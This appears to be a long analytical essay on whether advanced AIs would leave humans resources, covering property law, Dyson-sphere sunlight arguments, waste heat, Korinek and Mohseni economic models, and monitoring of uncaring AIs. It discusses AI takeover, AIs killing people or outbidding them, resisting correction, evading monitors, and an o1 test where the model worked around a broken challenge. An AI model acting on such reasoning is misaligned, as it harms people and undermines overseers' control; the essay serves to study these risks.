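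The law would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could happen much more often in a society that runs at digital speed. If a country has one upheaval per century and events speed up tenfold, a person who lives 80 years will go through eight. If they have an even chance of keeping their property each time, they have a 0.4% chance of keeping it through all eight.

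Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs have a further reason to respect property, because trade may be worth more to them than conquest. This requires that people have something AIs want to buy, or that they can make a war damaging enough. Suppose a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful deal that gives them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, it would expect about 98%, so it would accept peace only if people took less than about 2%. In a much larger economy, that share might still be enough for everyone to live on.

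The argument doesn't cover AIs that can defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and that gain nothing from trade. Salib and Goldstein think giving such AIs rights would make no difference, because the AIs would destroy humanity either way.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that the most capable AIs are the ones that matter in the long run. Once an AI needs nothing from people, the law restrains it only if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by breaking the law. For example, a 50% chance of a $10 million fine deters a theft worth $1 million, but not one worth $10 million. If another AI enforces the law, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. A rule built into the AI could also work, but Mohseni counts that as a form of alignment. On this view, law can't replace giving AIs the right values, because at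 least the enforcer must have them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest building an AI that permanently enforces a treaty or constitution. To make sure it has no hidden loyalties, the less advanced side could design it and the more advanced side inspect it. But people would have to build it while they could still make one powerful enough to restrain the other AIs.

Mohseni's argument also relies on assumptions, mainly that more capable AIs will depend less on people and become harder to punish. These are plausible but not proven in the paper. Mohseni agrees that people could keep what they have if AIs could get everything they wanted elsewhere. The conclusion that AIs would have to care almost perfectly about people applies only to AIs with insatiable goals. A satiable AI that already has enough gains very little from stealing $10 million, so even a small risk of punishment could deter it.

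Satiable AIs could also help enforce the law, because growth-maximizers could take their property as well as people's. Satiable AIs and people together might start out much stronger than the growth-maximizers, but they would have to act early or keep getting stronger. If they started with 99% of all resources and acquired no more, while the growth-maximizers started with 1% and doubled their holdings every year, the growth-maximizers would own more than they did within seven years.

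## Sunlight and heat: the cost of sparing the Earth

Even without a law to restrain them, growth-maximizing AIs might leave people alone if they could get nearly everything they wanted elsewhere. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AIs to notice that most resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. He also thinks that smarter machines will lose interest in people, as Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* reports. Some effective accelerationists go further and argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs, which would be far more capable than people, would have no use for the Earth.

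### A gap in the shell

The Sun shines in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance d it is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disk of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

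A growth-maximizing AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere or swarm. If it left a gap to let light reach the Earth, it would give up that share of the Sun's energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault won't send a stranger $77.18 just because he can easily afford to.

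Yudkowsky's answer to the accelerationists has five premises:

1. An AI that can always use more energy does slightly worse if it leaves the gap.
2. It will leave the gap only if it gets something better in return or cares about something on Earth.
3. People have nothing to sell that is worth more to it than the sunlight.
4. It doesn't care about people.
5. At least one AI wants all the light, and nobody stops it.

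The size of the solar system affects only how much the AI loses by sparing the Earth, which is part of the first premise. That loss is tiny, but an AI with no reason to accept it will avoid it.

The third premise is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle by which a lawyer gains from hiring an accountant who works more slowly than she does. That principle compares trading with not trading, but the AI could also take what it wants. If it could use the Earth's sunlight to make goods worth $77 to it, while people could use the same light to make goods it values at $1, it would do better to take the light. Yudkowsky compares people to horses after the invention of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

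The fifth premise matters because if 99 superintelligences each wanted a few gigawatts and one wanted everything, the Earth would still go dark unless the 99 stopped it. Yudkowsky expects there to be such an AI because AIs that keep working at hard problems are more profitable. If a company's AI escaped and ran harmlessly on a solar panel in the woods, the company would build another. Even a lazy AI might build one that wasn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get something done.

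As evidence, he cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, but o1 found a way to start it and collected the hidden text. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want the Sun's entire output.

The comparison with Arnault is also imperfect, because someone who asks him for $77 is requesting a gift, whereas people already receive their sunlight. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 wouldn't steal $77 from one either. But this difference would protect people only if an AI cared about it or feared the consequences of stealing.

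The AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun into machines, probably within 10,000 years, because the Sun's mass contains far more energy than it gives off as light. If the Sun were gone, a gap in the shell would not help, and the AI would have to light the Earth artificially. Doing this for a billion years by fusing the Sun's hydrogen would use roughly 6 parts in a trillion of the available energy. That is a smaller share than leaving a gap would take, but the AI would have to do something for people instead of just leaving them alone.

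### Whether slight care would be enough

The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would use up the Earth as well as the asteroids, since it doesn't have to choose between them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that complete indifference is unlikely. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain.

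People often pay prices that small. A trillionth of the world economy's output is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods that most people don't believe in. Arnault also gives to charity. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but points out that Arnault chooses the causes. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things picked at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend it on than that.

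Christiano argues that an AI is more likely to care about people than about a random cause, because people would have created it and it would have dealt with them from the beginning. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which leaves more room for some concern for people. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

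Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from the AIs' own preferences, or from a hope of trading with others who care about people, such as aliens. Greenblatt thinks a small motive would fail to prevent mass deaths about 20% of the time, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to prevent them.

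Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, because an AI might also kill people to seize power or to keep it. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both figures are judgments about what training would produce.

### What it costs to wait

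Christiano and Greenblatt both think that an AI that spared people would lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up. Its first factories, mines and power plants would be on Earth. If it built them as fast as possible, it could make the planet unlivable long before it had collectors around the Sun. As *If Anyone Builds It* notes, an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would also have to start on Earth, so it might make the planet unlivable before it had all it wanted.

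Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. If an AI can use its resources for 10 billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time. For an AI that stayed in the solar system, giving up the Earth's sunlight for all 10 billion years would mean losing as much sunlight as it would in a delay of four and a half years. For an AI that went on to collect the light of billions of stars, the Earth's sunlight would be almost worthless, but an early delay could still delay everything that followed.

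An AI that is impatient or has rivals gives up much more by sparing the Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The last row of the table assumes this growth rate.

| The AI's situation | What a month's delay costs it |
|---|---|
| No rivals, equal concern for each of the next 10 billion years | 0.0000000008% |
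| Discounts the future by 0.0012% a year | 0.0001% |
| Discounts the future by 1% a year | 0.08% |
| Discounts the future by 10% a year | 0.8% |
| Competes with an AI that doesn't wait | about 6% fewer resources than its rival |

Greenblatt warns that slight care might not be enough if the AI loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. An AI impatient enough to discount the future by just 1% a year would lose much more than that. Its loss from a month's delay, given in the second row, is about 100 million times the loss in the first row. But Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal.

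Christiano thinks competition between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total the AIs can obtain, but it might give one of them a much larger share. If growth doubles yearly, a two-day lead gives an AI only about 0.4% more. His scenario therefore requires much faster growth, or a conflict in which a very small advantage decides the winner.

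An AI might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence, and Soares argues that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Another participant in the discussion replied that guarding each person with several superintelligent AIs wouldn't take much more energy than the person's body already uses. In a 2026 forum post, John Clark Levin doubts that people would die as a mere side effect of industrial growth, because they would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

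### What an AI might choose to save

An AI could save people without saving the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less, and keeping only digital copies of their minds might use perhaps a trillionth. An AI that set aside very few resources for people would have a reason to choose shelters or digital copies.

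Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for eight billion people. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight the Earth intercepts. The rest drives the weather and keeps forests and oceans alive. An AI that cared only about human bodies would have no use for weather, forests or oceans unless people needed them.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very few of the ways an AI might care slightly about people would give them good lives. An AI might grant every wish, including the first one for everyone to die. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals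 alive.

This objection does not affect Christiano's estimate of the resources needed to spare the Earth. Even if sparing it takes a tiny fraction of an AI's resources and the AI cares about people a little, people can still end up with something they would never have chosen. Most of the alternatives need more planning than leaving people where they are, which is some reason to expect a barely interested AI to leave them there. But the AI would then also have to keep its own industry from overheating the planet.

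### The Earth's capacity to shed heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can get rid of only by radiating it into space. The planet's capacity to do this is a rival resource, because heat from one party's machines leaves less of it for everyone else. It is also open to anyone, like fish in the open sea.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface, the resulting waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases from human activity add. Waste heat therefore contributes very little to global warming today. A hundredfold increase in energy use would raise it to about 4 watts per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide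 in the air.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from a simple balance. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add Q watts per square metre, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat as well:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

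The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 20 TW to each of several levels, according to this formula.

| Energy use (TW) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Years at 1% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | | |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1.2°C | 460 | 7 |
| 10,400 | 20 | 6°C | 630 | 9 |
| 88,000 | 172 | 42°C | 840 | 12 |
| 200,000 | 390 | 79°C | 930 | 13 |

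Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C as a threshold because research on how species depend on one another suggests that rapid warming of that size could collapse the world's biodiversity. At 42°C of warming, Earth could begin to lose its water to space. They think the formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out further effects. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

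The last row matches a calculation in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, in which energy use grows tenfold every century and the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in 400 years. The formula gives a surface temperature of 94°C at that point, close to boiling. The physicist Tom Murphy has popularized similar calculations.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the limit less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. The difference between 12 years and 26 comes from the assumed rate of growth. To warm the Earth by 42°C in 26 years, energy use would have to grow by about 38% a year. Binder's yearly doubling is a forecast for output, and energy use would grow more slowly if machines became more efficient. But even if every machine used a tenth as much energy for the same work, yearly doubling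 would cancel the saving in a little over three years.

### Solar panels, shades and who overheats first

The amount of heat that energy use adds to the Earth depends on the source of the energy as well as the total. Wind turbines and dams use energy that would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels also use energy that was already arriving, but they are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb more of it. Suppose the ground reflects 30% of the light, and a panel reflects none and turns 20% into electricity. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the Earth absorbs an extra 30 watts and people get 20 watts of electricity, so each watt of electricity adds 1.5 watts of heat. A typical nuclear plant adds about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Solar power adds less heat on darker ground or with more efficient panels.

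People's basic needs take very little of the power that can be used on Earth without overheating it. Even a limit of 1°C of warming from waste heat would allow about 1,700 TW. A decent life with the best technology takes 485 watts per person, so 8.2 billion people would need about 4 TW, or 0.2% of that. But if an expanding user took the rest and kept going, its waste heat would make the planet hot for everyone, including a satiable AI that used only one kilowatt.

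Heat might be less of a problem for a growth-maximizing AI than for people. Many computer chips keep working at 80°C, although hotter surroundings make cooling harder. People, crops and livestock cannot survive temperatures nearly that high. Machines could therefore keep expanding well past the point at which people died, and the heat would give them little reason to stop sooner.

Shading the Earth could allow for more waste heat. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space as ways to do this. The shades would have to cut the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by about 9% to cancel 20 watts of waste heat per square metre. Cancelling 172 watts would take a 72% cut, leaving little light for crops. At that scale, people would lose much of their sunlight even if no AI had built anything around the Sun.

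### Moving industry off the planet

Energy used in space doesn't warm the Earth unless someone sends it here. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around and would eventually push a machine economy off the planet. Computer chips have little need to be on Earth, and space has more solar energy and minerals. Balbi and Lingam also treat expansion into space as a way to keep increasing energy use without overheating the home planet.

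This supports part of the accelerationists' claim, since expanding AIs would have good reasons to build most of their industry away from the Earth. But their industry could overheat the Earth before they move it. If energy use on Earth doubled every year from today's level, it would warm the planet by 6°C in about 9 years. At that rate, energy use would take about 44 years to match the Sun's whole output. So Christiano is probably right that damage to the climate is a more urgent danger than a shell around the Sun.

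A shell could overheat the Earth too. Its collectors would have to give off the energy they absorbed, mostly as infrared heat. If they sat between the Sun and the Earth and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but in a form plants can't use. If the AI also left a gap for sunlight, the Earth would receive nearly twice as much energy, and the formula gives a warming of more than 50°C. To spare the Earth, the AI would have to both let sunlight through and aim its waste heat away from the planet.

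The delay caused by an early limit on heat depends on how much industry is already in space. Suppose AIs agree to stop expanding on Earth when their industry in space is a tenth the size of their industry here, and the industry in space keeps doubling every year. They fall about three and a half years behind where unrestricted growth everywhere would have put them. That is much longer than Christiano's month, but it is less than half a billionth of 10 billion years.

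But if only one of two equal rivals obeyed the limit, the other would end up nearly 11 times as large. On Forethought's podcast in July 2026, Binder discussed why competition makes such restraint unstable. An AI that cared slightly about people might accept a loss of half a billionth for their sake, but it would have to care a great deal to let a rival grow that much larger.

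## Economic models of people and machines sharing scarce resources

An AI that stays on Earth and obeys the law still needs land, energy and chips. Several economic models describe how people would fare if machines used such resources for their own upkeep and growth. Their results differ mainly because of their assumptions about who owns the resources and what the machines' goals are.

### Machines as a second population

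Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as things people own. Korinek (2018) treats the two alike in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. Each uses part of the economy's output to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business.

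Output comes from work and a resource in fixed supply, such as land. In the simplest version, machines can do everything people do, and output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the amount of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. In a competitive market, landowners receive a share α of output. Each population grows when its members get more than they need and shrinks when they get less. The "Malthusian frontier" consists of the largest combinations of people and machines that the land can support indefinitely. Korinek named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow until food runs short.

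Suppose there are 100 units of land, α is 1/2, and every person and machine needs one unit of output. With no machines, the land supports 100 people. One more worker as productive as a person would add only half a unit of output, because more workers would share the same land. A machine that productive uses one unit but adds only half, so each machine on the frontier replaces one person.

A machine that does more than twice a person's work adds more than it uses, at least at first. If machines are four times as productive as people, 67 of them raise the number of people the land can support from 100 to 133. Further machines add less than they use, and that number falls.

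| Machine's productivity (person = 1) | Most people the land can support | Machines at that point | Most machines, with no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 133 | 67 | 400 |
| 10 | 278 | 222 | 1,000 |

In general, people do best with no machines if

(1 − α) A_m / s_m < A_h / s_h

where s_m and s_h are the amounts that a machine and a person need. Modest needs therefore help. In the example, a machine that needed half a unit of output would benefit people as soon as it was slightly more productive than a person.

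The last column shows that an economy can also run without people. Korinek argues that machines would not need people as customers because they can produce for other machines.

### Who collects the rent on land

With 133 people and 67 machines, people own all the land. Each machine earns exactly the one unit it needs, while each person earns only a quarter of a unit from work and the other three quarters from land. Korinek suggests picturing this either as people owning the machines or as the machines being "emancipated but broke".

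If machines own land too, they can spend the rent on multiplying. The next table keeps their productivity at four.

| Share of land that people own | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 67 |
| 50% | 93 | 218 |
| 10% | 22 | 361 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 |

With half the land and no trade with the machines, people could support a population of only 50. Trade nearly doubles that number, but the population is still smaller than if machines had never existed and people had kept all the land.

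In Korinek's "Iron Law of Population", the number of people and the value of their work both fall toward zero as machines keep improving. This does not happen if people keep all the property (as in the first row), if machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into people's goods (no resource overlap), or if machines need something that only human work can produce.

The simple version of the model gives a more hopeful result if people keep a fixed share of the land. If machines become ten times as productive as people, half the land supports 203 people and a tenth supports 50, because better machines raise the rent on land. The Iron Law therefore depends on people's share shrinking. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests that it might shrink because AIs could save more patiently, outwit people or use force. His proposed remedies include a guaranteed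 subsistence income and a "human reservation" of restricted property rights. If the restrictions banned land sales, they would prevent the kind of distress sale that ruined many Bengal peasants.

The assumption that people multiply until they have barely enough to live on doesn't fit rich countries today. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) describes this assumption as relevant to less developed countries and also allows for populations that grow at a fixed rate. People who had fewer children could use the same rent to live better. Similarly, satiable AIs that stopped copying themselves at 67 could leave enough for 133 people.

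The market cases support assuming that a resource is fixed over a few years, since power plants and memory factories take that long to build. Over decades, that assumption fits land much better than electricity or memory.

### When cheap goods make land more expensive

Machines could also affect land prices without using any land, by making other goods cheap. If food and clothes cost almost nothing, people might use the savings to bid for the same houses. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that this happens only if total spending on the cheap goods falls.

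The model has three goods. One is in fixed supply, such as land. Another is a general resource that people can consume directly. The third is an automated good, which machines make from the general resource. As the machines improve, they need less of the general resource to make each unit. The total rent on the fixed good is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the price of the automated good, and X is the quantity sold. β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and the general resource. People divide whatever they don't spend on the automated good between the other two in the ratio β to γ.

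Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so the rent is 60. Productivity then rises tenfold and the price falls by 90%.

| Increase in the quantity people buy | New spending on the automated good | New rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 | 92 |
| Tenfold | 40 | 60 |
| Fifteenfold | 60 | 40 |

How much more people buy depends on how quickly extra units lose value to them as they consume more. In an economy where everyone is alike, rent rises if doubling someone's consumption of the automated good cuts the value of another unit by more than half. Rent stays the same if that value drops by exactly half, as with the logarithmic curve, and falls if the value drops by less. Being easily satisfied with one good can therefore increase competition for another.

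Song's model assumes that making automated goods takes no land, and it predicts that insatiable demand for them would lower land rents. That prediction seems to contradict the evidence from Virginia. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while rents for processors rose, so total spending on computing probably grew even faster, which by Song's formula alone should have made land cheaper. But data centers need land, grid capacity and memory, so the model suits automated goods that use few scarce resources better than it suits today's AI.

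### Access to what remains scarce

Song also works out who gets to use the fixed good once people's spending on automated goods has settled:

share of use = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership

Purchasing power here means the money someone has left after buying automated goods, before counting rent from the fixed good. The weight δ is β/(β + γ), which equals 1/2 if people value the fixed good and the general resource equally.

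Suppose AIs have 90% of the purchasing power and people have 10%. If people own all the land, they use 55% of it and rent out the rest. If they own half, they use 30%, and if they own none, they use 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on how much they need. The model has no minimum requirement, so it can't represent starvation, and answering that question still requires the affordability condition from Bengal.

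Dividing land ownership equally can make land use less equal. Suppose one group has 80% of the purchasing power and 20% of the land, while another has the reverse, and each uses half the land. If the government gives each group ownership of half the land, the first group's use rises to 65%.

### Whether scarce compute keeps earning a rent

A fixed stock of computer chips need not earn a high rent forever. In one of Song's examples, producing the automated good requires both chips and the general resource, and people want only a fixed amount of the good. As the technology improves, producing that amount with the same chips takes less of the general resource. If the two inputs are equally important and productivity rises tenfold, both the general resource used and the rent on chips fall by 99%. The rent falls because each chip produces so much more that an additional one is worth very little.

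The result changes if customers want more tasks done than the chips can handle. Customers then bid for the available capacity, and its owners keep collecting rent even when running a task costs almost nothing.

Processor rents rose in 2026 while algorithms kept improving, which suggests that capacity was still the limit. If all buyers were satiable, better technology could eventually remove that limit. But a single growth-maximizing buyer with enough money could keep rents high for everyone.

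### Comparative advantage and its exception for energy

Many economists would object that people can earn money even if machines do every job better. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished 2026). Suppose an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 of value in the same appointment. The AI is the better doctor, but its computing power produces more value in engineering, so the human sees the patient.

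This works because computing power is limited and people don't need it to live. Smith says more computing power wouldn't undermine the argument, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it. He adds that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage by itself doesn't determine wages or the number of jobs. Smith recognizes that people might not earn enough to buy what they need if they compete with AI for energy. He writes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to let people starve.

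The price of the energy people need depends heavily on whether chips or electricity is scarce. Suppose a chip uses one kilowatt and does a software engineer's work, worth $29 an hour. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, most of the $29 goes to the chip's owner, and electricity might cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A decent life with the best technology takes about 4,250 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $130 at that price. If chips are plentiful and electricity is scarce, AI companies could bid nearly $29 per kilowatt-hour, and the same energy would cost about $123,000.

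Smith expects chips to remain a tighter limit than energy, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling every four years while energy prices have changed little. Current prices support his view. An H100 processor rents for $2.95 an hour, about 100 times the cost of a kilowatt-hour at 3 cents. But at those prices, expensive electricity would do little to discourage AI companies. A tenfold rise would add only 27 cents, or about 9%, to the hourly cost of the processor, while a household would pay ten times as much for the same electricity.

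Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's energy use or tax its owners before people starved. In the 2026 version, he calls for laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

### What happened to American horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but tractors and motor vehicles still replaced them, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Smith points out that food wasn't the main problem, since calories became cheaper. Horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

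Horses owned no land, so they were like the people in the last row of the ownership table. They also couldn't vote or bargain, and their owners controlled their breeding. People who own farmland and make their own laws are in a much better position. The comparison with horses is closer for people who have nothing to sell except their work.

### What people can get by bargaining

People might keep a share of resources because AIs need something from them. Mohseni's model works out how large that share could be. People and AIs divide one unit of resources, and people receive a share x. Their wellbeing is

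u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their wellbeing is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. Mohseni calls this baseline b_H.

AI then makes resources more useful to people. If s rises to 10, people need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. In general, this share, x_h, equals 1/s.

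An AI that doesn't care about people would give them resources only in return for what they add to its output. If it could produce 80% as much without them, it would give up at most 20% of resources to keep their help, which is more than the 10% they need. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up at most 5%, and people would end up worse off than before AI. Their work would still be worth something, as comparative advantage implies, but less than the 10% they need.

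People may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because an AI with much more bargaining power can pay them just enough to keep them working. Competition among AIs raises people's share toward the full value of their help. Competition among people lowers it, and if any of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each has to accept little more than it would get with no deal.

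Bargaining power therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, has that power today, but a typical household on the PJM grid doesn't. If a small group controlled the supply of chips, it could do well while most people ended up worse off.

Data centers still depend on people to build, supply and pay for them, so the market evidence can't show how an AI that didn't need people would behave.

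### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI can produce just as much without people, and people can't impose any cost on it, it leaves them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives people's wellbeing a weight a in the AI's preferences and its own goal a weight of 1 − a. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI kx_h of its own output, where k is its capability, and gives people a wellbeing of b_H. The AI gains from this only if

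a × b_H > (1 − a) × kx_h

Solving for a shows that the required weight is at least

kx_h / (kx_h + b_H)

The middle column of the table uses this bound with x_h = 0.1. In the last column, the value the AI gets from a given share of resources doesn't grow with its capability, so k stays at 1 in the formula.

| AI's capability (k) | Minimum weight if resources become more valuable to the AI | Minimum weight if they don't |
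|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.14 |

The exact numbers depend on the units used to compare people's wellbeing with the AI's goal. The rise toward 1 in the middle column doesn't depend on those units, but it does depend on the AI's goals being insatiable. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. About 42% of them required a weight of at least 0.9 when the AI's goal became more valuable with capability, and none did otherwise.

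Even the last column probably overstates the weight a satiable AI would need, because the formula treats each unit of resources as equally valuable to it. Suppose instead that its utility from a share y of resources is 1 − e^(−20y), a curve of the kind Forethought proposes. Giving up a tenth of all resources would then reduce its utility by about 0.000000013, so a weight of about two parts in 100 million would be enough. The required weight would be even smaller if greater capability let the AI satisfy its goal with fewer resources.

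Insatiable AIs could also become safer if AI made resources more useful to people as fast as it made them more useful to itself. If s rose to 1,000 while k rose to 100, people would need only a thousandth of all resources, and the bound would again be 0.14. Mohseni doubts that this can continue, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

### Whether an AI would have a reason to harm people

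Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that harming people would become less useful to AIs as it became easier. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who control no major governments. If people lost most of their influence, AIs would likewise have little reason to remove them. Barnett thinks people could still retire comfortably.

This is a good argument against expecting AIs to attack people as rivals. It's a weaker argument against expecting them to take people's resources, since farmers took most of the land hunter-gatherers once used, even where the hunter-gatherers posed little threat. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people clear forests without meaning to harm the animals living there. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and trade, and could enhance their abilities to keep up with AIs.

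Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI that wants paperclips can get more of them by owning property, and perhaps still more by also secretly starting a pandemic. This objection applies to a growth-maximizer, but much less to a satiable AI that already has enough paperclips.

Mohseni accepts that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who care only about consumption, since satisfying them takes few resources. But an AI that wanted more could make people worse off just by outbidding them for land and energy. The electricity market supports this part of the model, because data center companies raised household bills without wishing to harm anyone.

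People may also want to be able to correct an AI, and a small share of resources doesn't give them that. Suppose they put a weight c on having this control and would use it to correct the AI with probability r. If correction means the AI fails to achieve its goal, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will accept their control only if its care for people is at least

rg / (rg + c)

where g, between 0 and 1, is how fully the AI would otherwise achieve its goal. This assumes that no amount of consumption would make up for losing control entirely. If c and r are both 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs a weight of 0.5. If better oversight raises r to 0.9, the weight rises to 0.64.

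This requirement still applies when the AI is satiable. A satiable AI that has what it wants has a g close to 1, so correction could take away almost everything it values. But the requirement doesn't rise toward 1 as the AI becomes more capable. People could also reduce the requirement by promising to leave a corrected AI with the small amount it wants, if the AI believed them.

### Which AIs spread

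So far the model has treated all AIs as one. If there are many, and each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, those that leave a share for people grow more slowly. Suppose caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 15% of what those have. Uncaring AIs then lose 7.5% on average, which is less than the 10% that caring AIs give up, so they spread. If the monitors take 30% instead, the average loss is 15%, and a small group of uncaring AIs dies out.

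The result can change if the monitors are AIs too. Suppose uncaring monitors catch no one, and monitoring catches half of the uncaring AIs when nearly all monitors are reliable. With a 30% penalty, uncaring AIs die out only if they start as less than a third of the population. Above a third, the expected penalty falls below 10%, and they take over.
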